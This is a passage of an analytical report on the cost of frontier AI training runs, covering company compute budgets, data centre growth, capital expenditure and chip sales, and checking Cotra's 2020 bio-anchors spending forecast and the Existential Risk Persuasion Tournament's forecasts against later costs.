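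About half of the third-quarter bill, $5 billion, was for short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company can drop short-term capacity quickly, so multiplying that quarter by four may overstate what Anthropic will keep paying. But the same filing lists $895.4 billion of compute commitments, which would take 22 years to spend at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic evidently expects its bill to rise a lot further.

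### Why the final run is a small and changing share

GPT-4.5 accounted for about 8% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, based on the $5 billion figure. The other final runs of that period added little. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of the year, probably took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in the same range as GPT-4, and chips had become cheaper since GPT-4 was trained. About nine-tenths of the total went to experiments and other work outside the final runs.

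OpenAI's computing capacity has also become very large compared with what any single training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the company's disclosures of electrical power to estimate that its capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That capacity would supply the 246 million chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in six days, leaving the rest of the year for experiments and for serving about a billion users.

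The final run's share of research compute also varies from model to model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, even though OpenAI's research compute rose. OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training and had not yet worked out how to use much more compute there. Epoch AI thinks competition also gave OpenAI little time to try. If GPT-5 cost less than $390 million, its final run used under 5% of OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

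Fewer operations don't always mean a lower cost. Much of modern post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and much less in reinforcement learning. As developers move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, each operation in the final run becomes more expensive, and forecasts that convert FLOP into dollars at a fixed utilization will be too low.

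Despite these problems, the cost of the largest run in 2026 can be roughly estimated. If costs grow 2.4 to 3.5 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run will cost between $1.7 billion and $2.9 billion by December 2026. OpenAI's budget gives a similar figure. If half of the $50 billion goes to research, and one run takes 8% of that half, as GPT-4.5 did, the run would cost $2 billion. If the share is under 5%, as for GPT-5, it would cost $1.2 billion or less. The forecast by Cottier and colleagues of a $1.1 billion run by the start of 2027 therefore looks about right or somewhat low. But these estimates are extrapolations, and nobody has published the evidence about an actual model needed to test them.

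### Cheap models and spending at the frontier

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, seems to contradict this. Its developer reported training it for only a few million dollars, yet its quality was close to that of much more expensive American models. Some readers concluded that frontier training costs had collapsed.

The figure covered a single training run and excluded the research that led up to it. The accounts of two other Chinese companies give an idea of how much that leaves out. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, while the final training runs for all their released models cost around $30 million at each company. Counting only the final runs would have understated the companies' compute spending by a factor of four to eight.

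A company behind the frontier can also avoid some of the spending that the leaders had to do. Sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. It can also read about methods that worked, study the leading models' behaviour, or train on text that those models wrote. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. If such savings are large, followers should be able to skip many experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax's share of 23% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12% does not. MiniMax's share is high partly because of one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models it also falls to about 12%, though that calculation excludes their final runs while still counting their research in the total. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because it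 covers only three companies and the estimates have wide error margins.

Spending kept rising after DeepSeek-V3 appeared. OpenAI had finished its roughly $390 million run a few months earlier, and xAI released its $490 million model seven months after DeepSeek-V3. In the year that followed, OpenAI's compute bill more than doubled. Cheap models lower the cost of matching performance that others have already reached. The forecast growth rates are for the most expensive runs, which did not include DeepSeek-V3.

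### The largest data centres

The hardware available for a single training run has grown faster than the known cost of runs. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, became the largest AI data centre, with 100,000 H100s. The computing capacity of the largest centre has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest at the end of 2025, with 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 by May 2026. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is now the largest, with 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's dashboard.

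Epoch AI's table of sites does not include prices, but *The finances of AI*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The largest sites are now about that size, so the largest of all probably cost several tens of billions of dollars. GPT-4's cluster cost $800 million in 2022. An increase from $800 million to $38 billion in a little over four years is growth of about 2.5 times a year, the same rate that Cottier and colleagues found for cluster costs up to 2023.

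The match is inexact, partly because the $38 billion pays for buildings, cooling and power equipment as well as the hardware that Cottier and colleagues counted. More importantly, perhaps nobody will ever use a whole site for one model. Colossus 2 serves three companies: SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called), the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. SpaceXAI has also rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, its competitor, in a deal that includes part of Colossus 2 and could be worth $15 billion a year. The cost of a site is therefore an upper limit on the cluster cost of a run, and the actual cost may be several times lower.

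Known plans suggest slower growth after 2026. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.5 times the present record in about 14 months, a growth rate of roughly 2.2 times a year. Companies could still announce a larger site, but they would have to do so soon, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. They could also expand an existing site.

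### Capital expenditure

Nine large cloud companies will invest $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Five are American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). TrendForce expects them to invest more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, and has raised its growth forecast for that year from 50% to 60%.

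S&P Global Ratings forecasts a similar sum for a different group, the five American companies and SpaceX. It expects them to spend more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). Both forecasts are higher than past growth would suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure was growing by a fairly steady 70% a year. It expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or nearly 1% of world output.

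These sums are of little use for estimating the cost of a training run. Grok 4's training cost of $490 million was about a thousandth of what the nine companies invested in 2025. Much of the money pays for inference, the systems that choose advertisements and videos, and computing that the companies rent to others. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15–20%.

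Capital expenditure matters more as a limit. At its fastest, it has roughly doubled in a year, while the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, so those runs have taken a growing share of the hardware. Their share is still tiny, so it can keep growing for some years.

Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices rather than more computing. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. At prices 30% higher, the chip-hours used to train Grok 4 would cost $640 million. Epoch AI also estimates that memory makes up 63% of a chip's component costs, up from 52% at the start of 2024. A cost estimate for a 2026 model based on rental prices would include this inflation, which could be mistaken for growth in the size of training runs.

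### Chip sales

The money is reaching chipmakers quickly. In May 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, 85% more than a year earlier, according to *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (2026). It projected about $91 billion for the following quarter, roughly 95% more than a year before. Nvidia's revenue leaves out a growing part of the market. Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to produce, added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

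The total computing capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Some of the data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find this statistically significant. Any slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

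Growth of 2.5 times a year is half the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. The sixfold growth of 2023 could have supported that fivefold pace without giving the largest training runs a bigger share of new chips. At the present rate, their share has to double every year to sustain that pace.

The 2.5-fold growth in computing capacity sold is also a little low given the growth in spending. If capital expenditure doubles and each dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much computing power, the capacity sold should grow about threefold. The difference may come from spending on buildings and power supply, or from timing, because companies often pay for equipment in a different quarter from when the chipmaker records the sale.

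### Private investment

Private investors put $345 billion into AI companies in 2025, 2.3 times as much as in 2024. Stanford HAI counts about half of it, $171 billion, as investment in companies working on generative AI, and $143 billion as investment in AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. The two categories overlap, and neither shows spending on frontier training separately. Much of the increase came from very large deals. There were 28 investments of more than $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024, and OpenAI announced a $40 billion round.

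Private investment is the weakest guide to training costs among the figures here, because it depends on how optimistic investors are. It fell from $145 billion in 2021 to $104 billion in 2023, while the cost of the most expensive training run rose from about $4 million to $40 million.

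## Cotra's 2020 projection from company budgets and megaprojects

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast training spending in order to answer a different question: when will anyone be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI)? Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows the true number, so she used comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. They include the computing power of a human brain, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. The requirement falls over time as algorithms improve. Meanwhile, the compute that a developer can afford rises:

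affordable compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

TAI is affordable in a given year if the requirement has fallen below this amount, and her best guess was a 46% chance of that by 2050. She told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI research, that TAI meant software that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

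In Cotra's forecast, the cost of the largest training run rises quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years as companies draw on their budgets, and finally levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The amounts are in 2020 dollars and cover only the final training run.

### The $1 billion run of 2025

The most expensive published run Cotra knew of was for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II. It took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which she priced at roughly $1 million using cloud rental rates. She guessed that companies had already trained unreleased models 2 to 8 times larger, at a cost of $2–8 million. Her forecast is for the largest run anyone completes, including secret ones.

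Cotra argued that a $1 billion run by 2025 would require spending to double about every six months, which seemed consistent with the recent trend and with the resources of companies such as Google. Ten doublings in five years turn $1 million into about $1 billion. If spending started at $2–8 million, it would need only seven to nine doublings, or one every seven to nine months. Both rates are much slower than the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI reported for compute in 2018.

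Cotra also thought that excitement about deep learning was already strong enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a training run, even if it produced only promising research or a modestly useful product. This argument supports a figure somewhat below $1 billion. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's assumptions with the results of a forecasting tournament, also gives Cotra's conservative estimate for 2025 as $300 million.

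Cotra considered it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. The most expensive models in Epoch AI's records for those years cost $2 million and $4 million. Those are amortized costs, which need to be roughly doubled to compare with her rental prices. If a secret model was also eight times larger than the published ones, the figures become $32 million and $64 million. Even on that generous assumption, spending was below her projection by the end of 2021. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, would have cost about $80 million at rental prices.

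### Company budgets and the $100 billion run of 2040

For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company would be willing and able to spend if it had already paid for a $1 billion run and had the prospect of training a transformative model. Her estimate has four steps:

1. **Cash.** At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion.
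2. **Borrowing.** The market value of such companies was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought one of them could borrow 10–50% of its market value for a single risky project, which would add $100–500 billion.
3. **Growth.** If AI kept improving, these companies would make up a larger share of the economy and could borrow more. She concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a TAI project by about 2040.
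4. **The final run's share.** The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for the final run.

From this she estimated that a company would spend about $100 billion on the final run in 2040. Cash of $100 billion plus $100–500 billion of borrowing gives a project budget of $200–600 billion. Dividing that by 2 to 10 gives a wide range of $20–300 billion for the final run, before any growth in the companies. The geometric mean of the two ends is $77 billion, so $100 billion is a reasonable summary of the range.

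Cotra described the rise from $1 billion to $100 billion as a doubling time of about two years. A hundredfold increase over 15 years is 6.64 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Doubling exactly every two years would lead to a $181 billion run in 2040. This rounding matters much less than the uncertainty about the budget and the final run's share, which together span a factor of 15.

The last step looks optimistic so far. In 2020, Cotra estimated that the whole project would cost 10 to 100 times as much as the final run, and expected this ratio to fall because companies would have more reason to reduce it as runs became expensive. But GPT-4.5's final run took about 8% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, a ratio of about 12 before counting salaries. At that ratio, a $500 billion budget would pay for a final run of only about $40 billion. The comparison is loose, though, because a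 year's research spending covers more than one project.

### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

To set an upper limit on spending, Cotra looked for the largest effort that a country might make. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, an average of 0.34% a year. The Apollo Moon programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% a year.

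Cotra expected TAI to be worth more than either, both economically and strategically. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the role of computing in AI forecasts, explains that she therefore allowed a project to cost up to 1% of GDP a year for up to five years. The total would be at most 5% of one year's GDP, which is more than Apollo cost. Assuming the final training run accounts for a fifth of that total, it could cost 1% of one year's GDP. Once spending reaches that ceiling, it grows only as fast as the largest economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year, close to the US average of recent decades.

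Carey had used the same limit in a 2018 analysis. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, he calculated that spending would reach 1% of US GDP within 3.5 to 10 years if it followed the trend of the time. When the earliest of those dates passed, the most expensive known training run cost about $4 million. Spending had grown far more slowly than the trend he used, so the missed date provides no evidence about the limit itself.

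### What the forecast implies for 2025 to 2050

One percent of US output was $233 billion in 2021. If output grows 3% a year, this ceiling reaches $409 billion in 2040 and $549 billion in 2050. The table combines the ceiling with three doubling times for spending, each starting from $1 billion in 2025. With the middle doubling time, spending reaches exactly $100 billion in 2040.

| Year | Doubling every 2 years | Every 2.3 years | Every 2.5 years | Ceiling |
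|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $262 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $4 billion | $304 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $22 billion | $16 billion | $352 billion |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $100 billion | $64 billion | $409 billion |
| 2045 | $474 billion | $464 billion | $256 billion | $474 billion |
| 2050 | $549 billion | $549 billion | $549 billion | $549 billion |

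All three paths reach the ceiling before 2050, in about 2043, 2045 and 2047. The cost of the largest run therefore grows 549-fold over the 25 years on each path, an average of 29% a year. With a two-year doubling time, it grows 41% a year until it reaches the ceiling and 3% a year afterwards. Growth in the table slows abruptly at the ceiling, but Cotra's model uses a logistic curve, which slows gradually as it approaches its limit, so the model's values near the ceiling would be somewhat lower.

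The ceiling affects the projection for 2050 more than the doubling time does. Cotra based the ceiling on national output, but the companies that train frontier models sell worldwide and raise money from investors in many countries. World output is about four times US output, and a ceiling of 1% of world output would be about $2.2 trillion in 2050. With a two-year doubling time, spending would reach that ceiling in about 2047, and average growth would be 36% a year.

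The model also uses only this one path for spending. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), criticised the model for treating hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges, which made its conclusions too confident. The same criticism applies to spending, because Cotra's own inputs allow a wide range.

### The 2.5-year doubling time

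Summaries of Cotra's forecast often give a doubling time of 2.5 years instead of two. Hadshar explains that 2.5 years is the model's setting for the doubling time of spending at the start of the period, in 2025. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's comparison and agreed that it made sense to treat 2.5 years as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

The doubling time alone cannot describe the model's whole period, which runs to 2100. Thirty doublings from $1 billion would make a run cost a billion times as much, far above any ceiling. The table implies an average doubling time of 2.7 years up to 2050, but most of the slowdown comes near the end of that period. Reproducing the forecast therefore requires both the ceiling and the doubling time.

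The number is also easy to confuse with two others in Cotra's work. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and she defined TAI as AI that would make the economy double every 2.5 years.

### How the 2025 forecast turned out

In August 2022, Cotra brought her median date for TAI forward from 2050 to 2040. However, technology companies had lost a lot of market value that year, and Hadshar quotes her as saying that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 now seemed a little less likely.

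The most expensive known final training run of 2025, for Grok 4, cost about $490 million. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the run cost roughly $390 million in Cotra's 2020 dollars. Her central forecast was about 2.5 times too high, and her conservative figure of $300 million was somewhat too low. Both she and Epoch AI priced the computing at rental rates, so the figures are comparable.

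Cotra could still be right if there was a larger secret run. If costs grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year from Grok 4's release in July, the largest run at the end of 2025 would have cost about $750–900 million. An unreleased model, or one released in 2026, might have cost more than $1 billion. OpenAI's research compute budget of $8.3 billion was large enough for such a run, but there is no public evidence of one.

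Cotra's $1 billion was a forecast of the computing cost of a single training run, so the cost of a whole cluster should not count for or against it. As a forecast of cluster cost, it would have been too low. Epoch AI's estimate of the size of GPT-4.5's cluster implies a cost of $2–5 billion in 2024, assuming roughly $50,000 for each chip with its server and networking.

An extrapolation that Epoch AI published in early 2023 came closer. It projected $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, but it had the advantage of more than two additional years of data. At the study's slow growth rate of 1.6 times a year, the cost would pass $233 billion around 2040, a few years before Cotra's path reaches its ceiling.

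*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend and attributes most of her error about TAI to algorithmic progress, which was much faster than she assumed. That verdict seems fair for the level of spending in 2025, because an error of 2.5 times is small for a five-year forecast of something that had to grow more than a hundredfold. Her growth rate after 2025 looks much less accurate. She expected the cost to grow by about 1.4 times a year at first, while the measured trends are 2.4 to 3.5 times a year. If growth continues at even 2.4 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run will cost about $20 billion in 2020 dollars at the start of 2030, compared with the $4–5.7 billion in the table.

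### Objections to the megaproject comparison

In 2023, Rose Hadshar thought $1 billion was too high for 2025 and chose $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative and central figures. Her main reaction was that the forecast rests on many assumptions, so it could be wrong in many ways. She also thought some of Cotra's assumptions about later spending were upper bounds rather than median estimates.

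Cotra's $100 billion is what a company would pay if it could see that the run might produce TAI, and companies may never have such a clear prospect. The assumption suits her purpose, because she wanted to know when someone could afford TAI once it was within reach, but it is one reason her path is less suitable as a forecast of what companies will actually spend. In 2022 she described a future without TAI in which developers would be spending only tens of billions of dollars on training by the 2040s or 2050s.

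Hadshar raised similar doubts about the ceiling. A government might organise a project on the scale of Apollo, or it might not get involved. Without government involvement, a company could spend 1% of GDP on one run only if wealth became very concentrated. She agreed that spending was unlikely to go above the ceiling, but her median guess was lower, and she lengthened the doubling time to three years. Starting from $650 million, her figures imply growth of 26% a year and a run of about $210 billion in 2050.

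Companies have since shown that they can raise money on this scale without a government project. Four American companies planned capital expenditure of about $650 billion for 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. That is an average of 0.5% each, compared with 0.9% a year for Apollo. Anthropic alone has $895.4 billion of compute commitments, although it will pay for them over many years and use much of the capacity to serve customers. Cotra expected a company to be able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by 2040, so she was too cautious about how much money companies could raise.

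Comparing AI spending with past megaprojects in inflation-adjusted dollars exaggerates its relative size, because the US economy is much larger than it was in the 1940s and 1960s. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* cites a Reuters report that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, compared with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo after inflation. At the same shares of today's GDP, the Manhattan Project would cost about $540 billion and Apollo about $1.2 trillion.

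Hadshar's objection about concentrated wealth has weakened, but spending so far supports Hadshar's doubts about a single run. Companies have not shown that they would spend close to 1% of GDP on one model. Grok 4's final run cost about 0.0016% of US GDP, so a run at Cotra's ceiling would take more than 600 times that share.

A government could change that by pooling the companies' resources. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* examines a US project that invests the same share of GDP in computing as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program received at its peak. It concludes that, even with limits on electricity, such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, using about 400 times the compute of Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the run would cost almost $200 billion, an amount Cotra's projected spending does not reach until the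 2040s. Newer chips would make the run cheaper. The estimate assumes ample investment and political support, which Hadshar doubted a government would provide.

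## Forecasts by superforecasters and expert panels

Cotra based her forecast on what a company or a country could afford. Two years later, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave far lower figures for the cost of the largest AI experiment. The median superforecaster expected $35 million in 2024 and about $300 million in 2050. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained in 2024, cost more than the forecast for 2050.

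The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June 2022 until forecasts closed on 31 October. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had forecast short-run questions accurately in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biosecurity or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate biological risks, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate and revision. The organisers also rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

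### The spending question and the answers

Question 46 asked forecasters for the amount "spent on compute" in the most expensive AI experiment up to each of three dates: the end of 2024, of 2030 and of 2050. Unreleased models counted, and a panel of experts would settle the answer if no authoritative source existed. The wording does not specify whether "spent" means rental, amortized or purchase cost, and these can differ by a factor of 20 for the same model.

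Far fewer people answered the questions about AI hardware, spending and efficiency than the tournament's size suggests. Hadshar reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), a second comparison written with the institute, reports that 14 to 19 experts answered such questions, of whom only five to seven specialised in AI.

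Each forecaster gave a median and four other percentiles. The 5th percentile is a figure that the forecaster thought 95% likely to be exceeded, and the 95th is one that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. The institute then took the median answer across the group for each percentile. For superforecasters, the results were as follows, with the 2050 figures worked out from the doubling times:

| Percentile | End of 2024 | Doubling time to 2050 | Growth per year | End of 2050 |
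|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | $10 million | 11.2 years | 6.4% | $50 million |
| Median | $35 million | 8.4 years | 8.6% | $300 million |
| 95th | $70 million | 6.7 years | 11% | $1 billion |

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, so they expected growth to slow. They expected spending to rise about 19% a year until 2030 and under 6% a year after that. The experts' median for 2024 was $60 million, and their growth rates ranged from 5.7% to 19.5% a year. Over 26 years, the lower rate multiplies spending by about four and the higher one by about 100.

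Experts started with much higher spending forecasts than superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs slightly. By contrast, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views on the tournament's main subject. The experts' original spending forecasts were closer to the truth than their revised ones. This is weak evidence that discussion made the forecasts less accurate, because fewer than 20 experts answered and a few people's revisions could have moved the median.

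### Why the range of growth rates is too narrow

Nobody in the tournament forecast a growth rate. Hadshar inferred the rates by pairing like percentiles: the 5th percentile for 2024 with the 5th for 2050, and the 95th with the 95th. For superforecasters, the calculation for the upper end is:

($1 billion ÷ $70 million)^(1/26) − 1 = 11% a year

This method assumes that if spending turns out high in 2024, it will also turn out high in 2050, by a matching amount. Much of the uncertainty then cancels out. But spending could start low and rise quickly, or start high and stagnate. Crossing the percentiles gives those cases:

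- From $10 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2050, spending grows 19% a year.
- From $70 million in 2024 to $50 million in 2050, it shrinks by 1.3% a year.

The crossed range of −1.3% to 19% is too wide for a 90% interval, because each end requires two unlikely outcomes at once. If the 2024 and 2050 figures were independent and each followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the interval would be roughly 1% to 16%. The true range probably lies between that and Hadshar's 6.4% to 11%, since a forecaster who expects high spending in 2024 will usually expect it in 2050 too.

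Taking medians across the group also hides disagreement between its members. One forecaster gave extremely high figures for the distant future, reasoning that AI might cause explosive economic growth. Such a view barely affects the median of 31 answers, even at the 95th percentile.

The correction barely changes the comparison with past growth. Amortized training costs have grown by about 140% a year since 2016, more than seven times the highest rate that even the crossed percentiles imply.

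### How the forecasts turned out

GPT-4.5's final training run cost about $390 million at rental prices, 11 times the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 and 6.5 times the experts'. The estimate is uncertain, but even the low end of its 80% range, $200 million, is almost three times the superforecasters' 95th percentile. Both medians were also too low by other measures of cost, since the amortized cost might be half the rental figure and the purchase price of the cluster would be several billion dollars.

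The later forecasts have been no more accurate. The largest training run of 2024 cost almost four times the median forecast for 2030, and it exceeded the median forecast for 2050 even after adjusting for inflation. If costs have followed their recent trend since Grok 4, the largest run so far has also exceeded the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2050, about $1 billion.

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice the cost of training Grok 4, the most expensive known run of that year, or 2.5 times after adjusting for inflation. Her forecast was much closer than the tournament's, although she made it two years earlier and for a later year.

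The superforecasters' median for 2024 was out of date when they submitted it. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, which cost about $80 million at rental prices, more than even the superforecasters' 95th percentile. Fortune reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost at "more than" $100 million, though he may have included more than the final training run.

### Why forecasters expected so little growth

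Each team summarised its members' arguments in a written rationale. According to one of these, quoted by Hadshar, forecasters disagreed mainly because they used different methods. Those with low figures multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Those with high figures followed Cotra and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects. The first method depends heavily on the current cost, which the forecasters did not know.

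One team wrote that "training cost seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. Another put GPT-3's cost at only $4.6 million, an estimate that Fortune traces to the cloud company Lambda.

The observation was roughly right. In Epoch AI's records, the highest amortized training cost grew by only about 8% a year in the three years before GPT-4. The superforecasters' median forecast implies nearly the same rate, 8.6% a year. Whether or not they intended to, they projected those three years of slow growth forward for another 26 years.

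But training runs kept growing. Using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Google's PaLM took about eight times as much compute in 2022 as GPT-3 had in 2020, at about one and a half times the amortized cost. Developers were getting more computation for their money, partly because of Google's cheap TPU chips and probably also because of a one-time switch to less precise number formats. Forecasters who tracked compute as well as spending had a reason to expect costs to start rising again.

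The team that mentioned GPT-3 also compared it with the trend in OpenAI's 2018 estimate of compute growth. To be "on trend" in 2021, the largest experiment would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. The team cited a post by the research group AI Impacts, which had correctly argued that such growth could last only a few more years, because it would lead to a $200 billion run by 2023 or 2024. However, the end of roughly tenfold annual growth does not imply that costs will stay flat, because growth of two to four times a year fits the same evidence.

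A few months before the tournament, DeepMind published results on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, showing that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. One team inferred that there would not be enough data to train models above roughly 100 billion parameters well, and wrote that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla".

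Fortune cites reports that GPT-4 has between 1 trillion and 1.8 trillion parameters, 14 to 26 times as many as Chinchilla. Parameter counts are a poor guide to cost, but GPT-4 also took about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla, and Grok 4 took about 850 times as much.

The team mistakenly treated Chinchilla's finding about the ratio of data to parameters as a limit on the size of training runs. Chinchilla showed that developers should increase data along with parameters, which makes a run more expensive. Developers found more text than the team expected, and later used a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training material. One forecaster doubted that the data shortage would last, because other kinds of data, such as video, had more room to grow. The supply of text may still become a limit, but it did not hold down spending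 in the period for which the forecasts can be checked.

Several teams expected better chips, better algorithms and the reuse of existing models to offset the cost of training larger ones. One team predicted that costs would level off after 2030 and might fall.

Prices have since dropped faster than any of these teams suggested. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

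Spending rose despite lower prices. OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025, and Anthropic's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year. AI companies and their customers have increased their purchases by more than enough to offset the lower prices, and have also moved to more capable and more expensive models as these became available.

Epoch AI's figure is for running models, so it is only indirect evidence about the cost of training them. More direct evidence also shows training becoming cheaper. Computing power per dollar has risen by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, enough to cut the cost of a fixed-size run by about a third annually. Developers instead increased the size of the largest runs about fivefold a year. The forecasters were right that a given level of performance would become cheaper, but their question was about the largest experiment,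 and frontier companies used their savings to make it larger.

The superforecasters also expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years. Combined with their spending forecast, this implies that the largest training run of 2050 would use about 700 times as much compute as the largest of 2024. At the growth rate measured since 2020, training compute would increase that much in only about four years.

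### The lesser arguments

Some teams pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and one wrote, "The days of 'easy money' may be over". This was a reasonable view of 2022, when technology shares had fallen sharply, but a poor basis for a forecast to 2050. Nine large cloud companies, including Meta and Google, invested about $465 billion in 2025.

Another argument was that nobody would want to run an experiment for more than a few months, which might cap its cost. Training runs have stayed short, with GPT-4.5's probably lasting three to six months, but a developer can spend more in the same time by using more chips. GPT-4 was trained on roughly 26,000 chips, and GPT-4.5 on an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 newer, more expensive ones.

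A few forecasters suspected that recent large models were "just researchers showing off" and that companies would stop once they saw how little profit the models brought. Revenue has since given companies a reason to continue, although OpenAI still spends far more than it earns.

One team had a better argument for its low forecast. It suggested that total spending on training might rise a good deal while each experiment stayed small, because developers would build systems from separately trained parts. Developers have not adopted modular systems in the way the team described, but spending has spread over many experiments, and OpenAI's final runs have used only a small share of its research compute. Forecasters who expected total spending and the cost of the largest run to diverge were partly right, although both ended up far higher than the tournament's medians.

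The arguments for high spending have held up better. Teams mentioned strong competition between wealthy companies and said investment would likely grow as AI created more value, and both happened. They also raised the possibility of a national or international megaproject, which so far has not been necessary. The most extreme argument was that AI itself would run the research. One team wrote, "Automatic experiments run by AI are beyond valuation". That is hard to turn into a number for 2050, but it is a reason for forecasts to have an upper tail that extends well beyond $1 billion.

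The team that expected spending to rise as AI created value was still cautious about the short term. Its median forecast for 2024 was $25 million, below the superforecasters' overall figure.

### What forecasters could have known before ChatGPT

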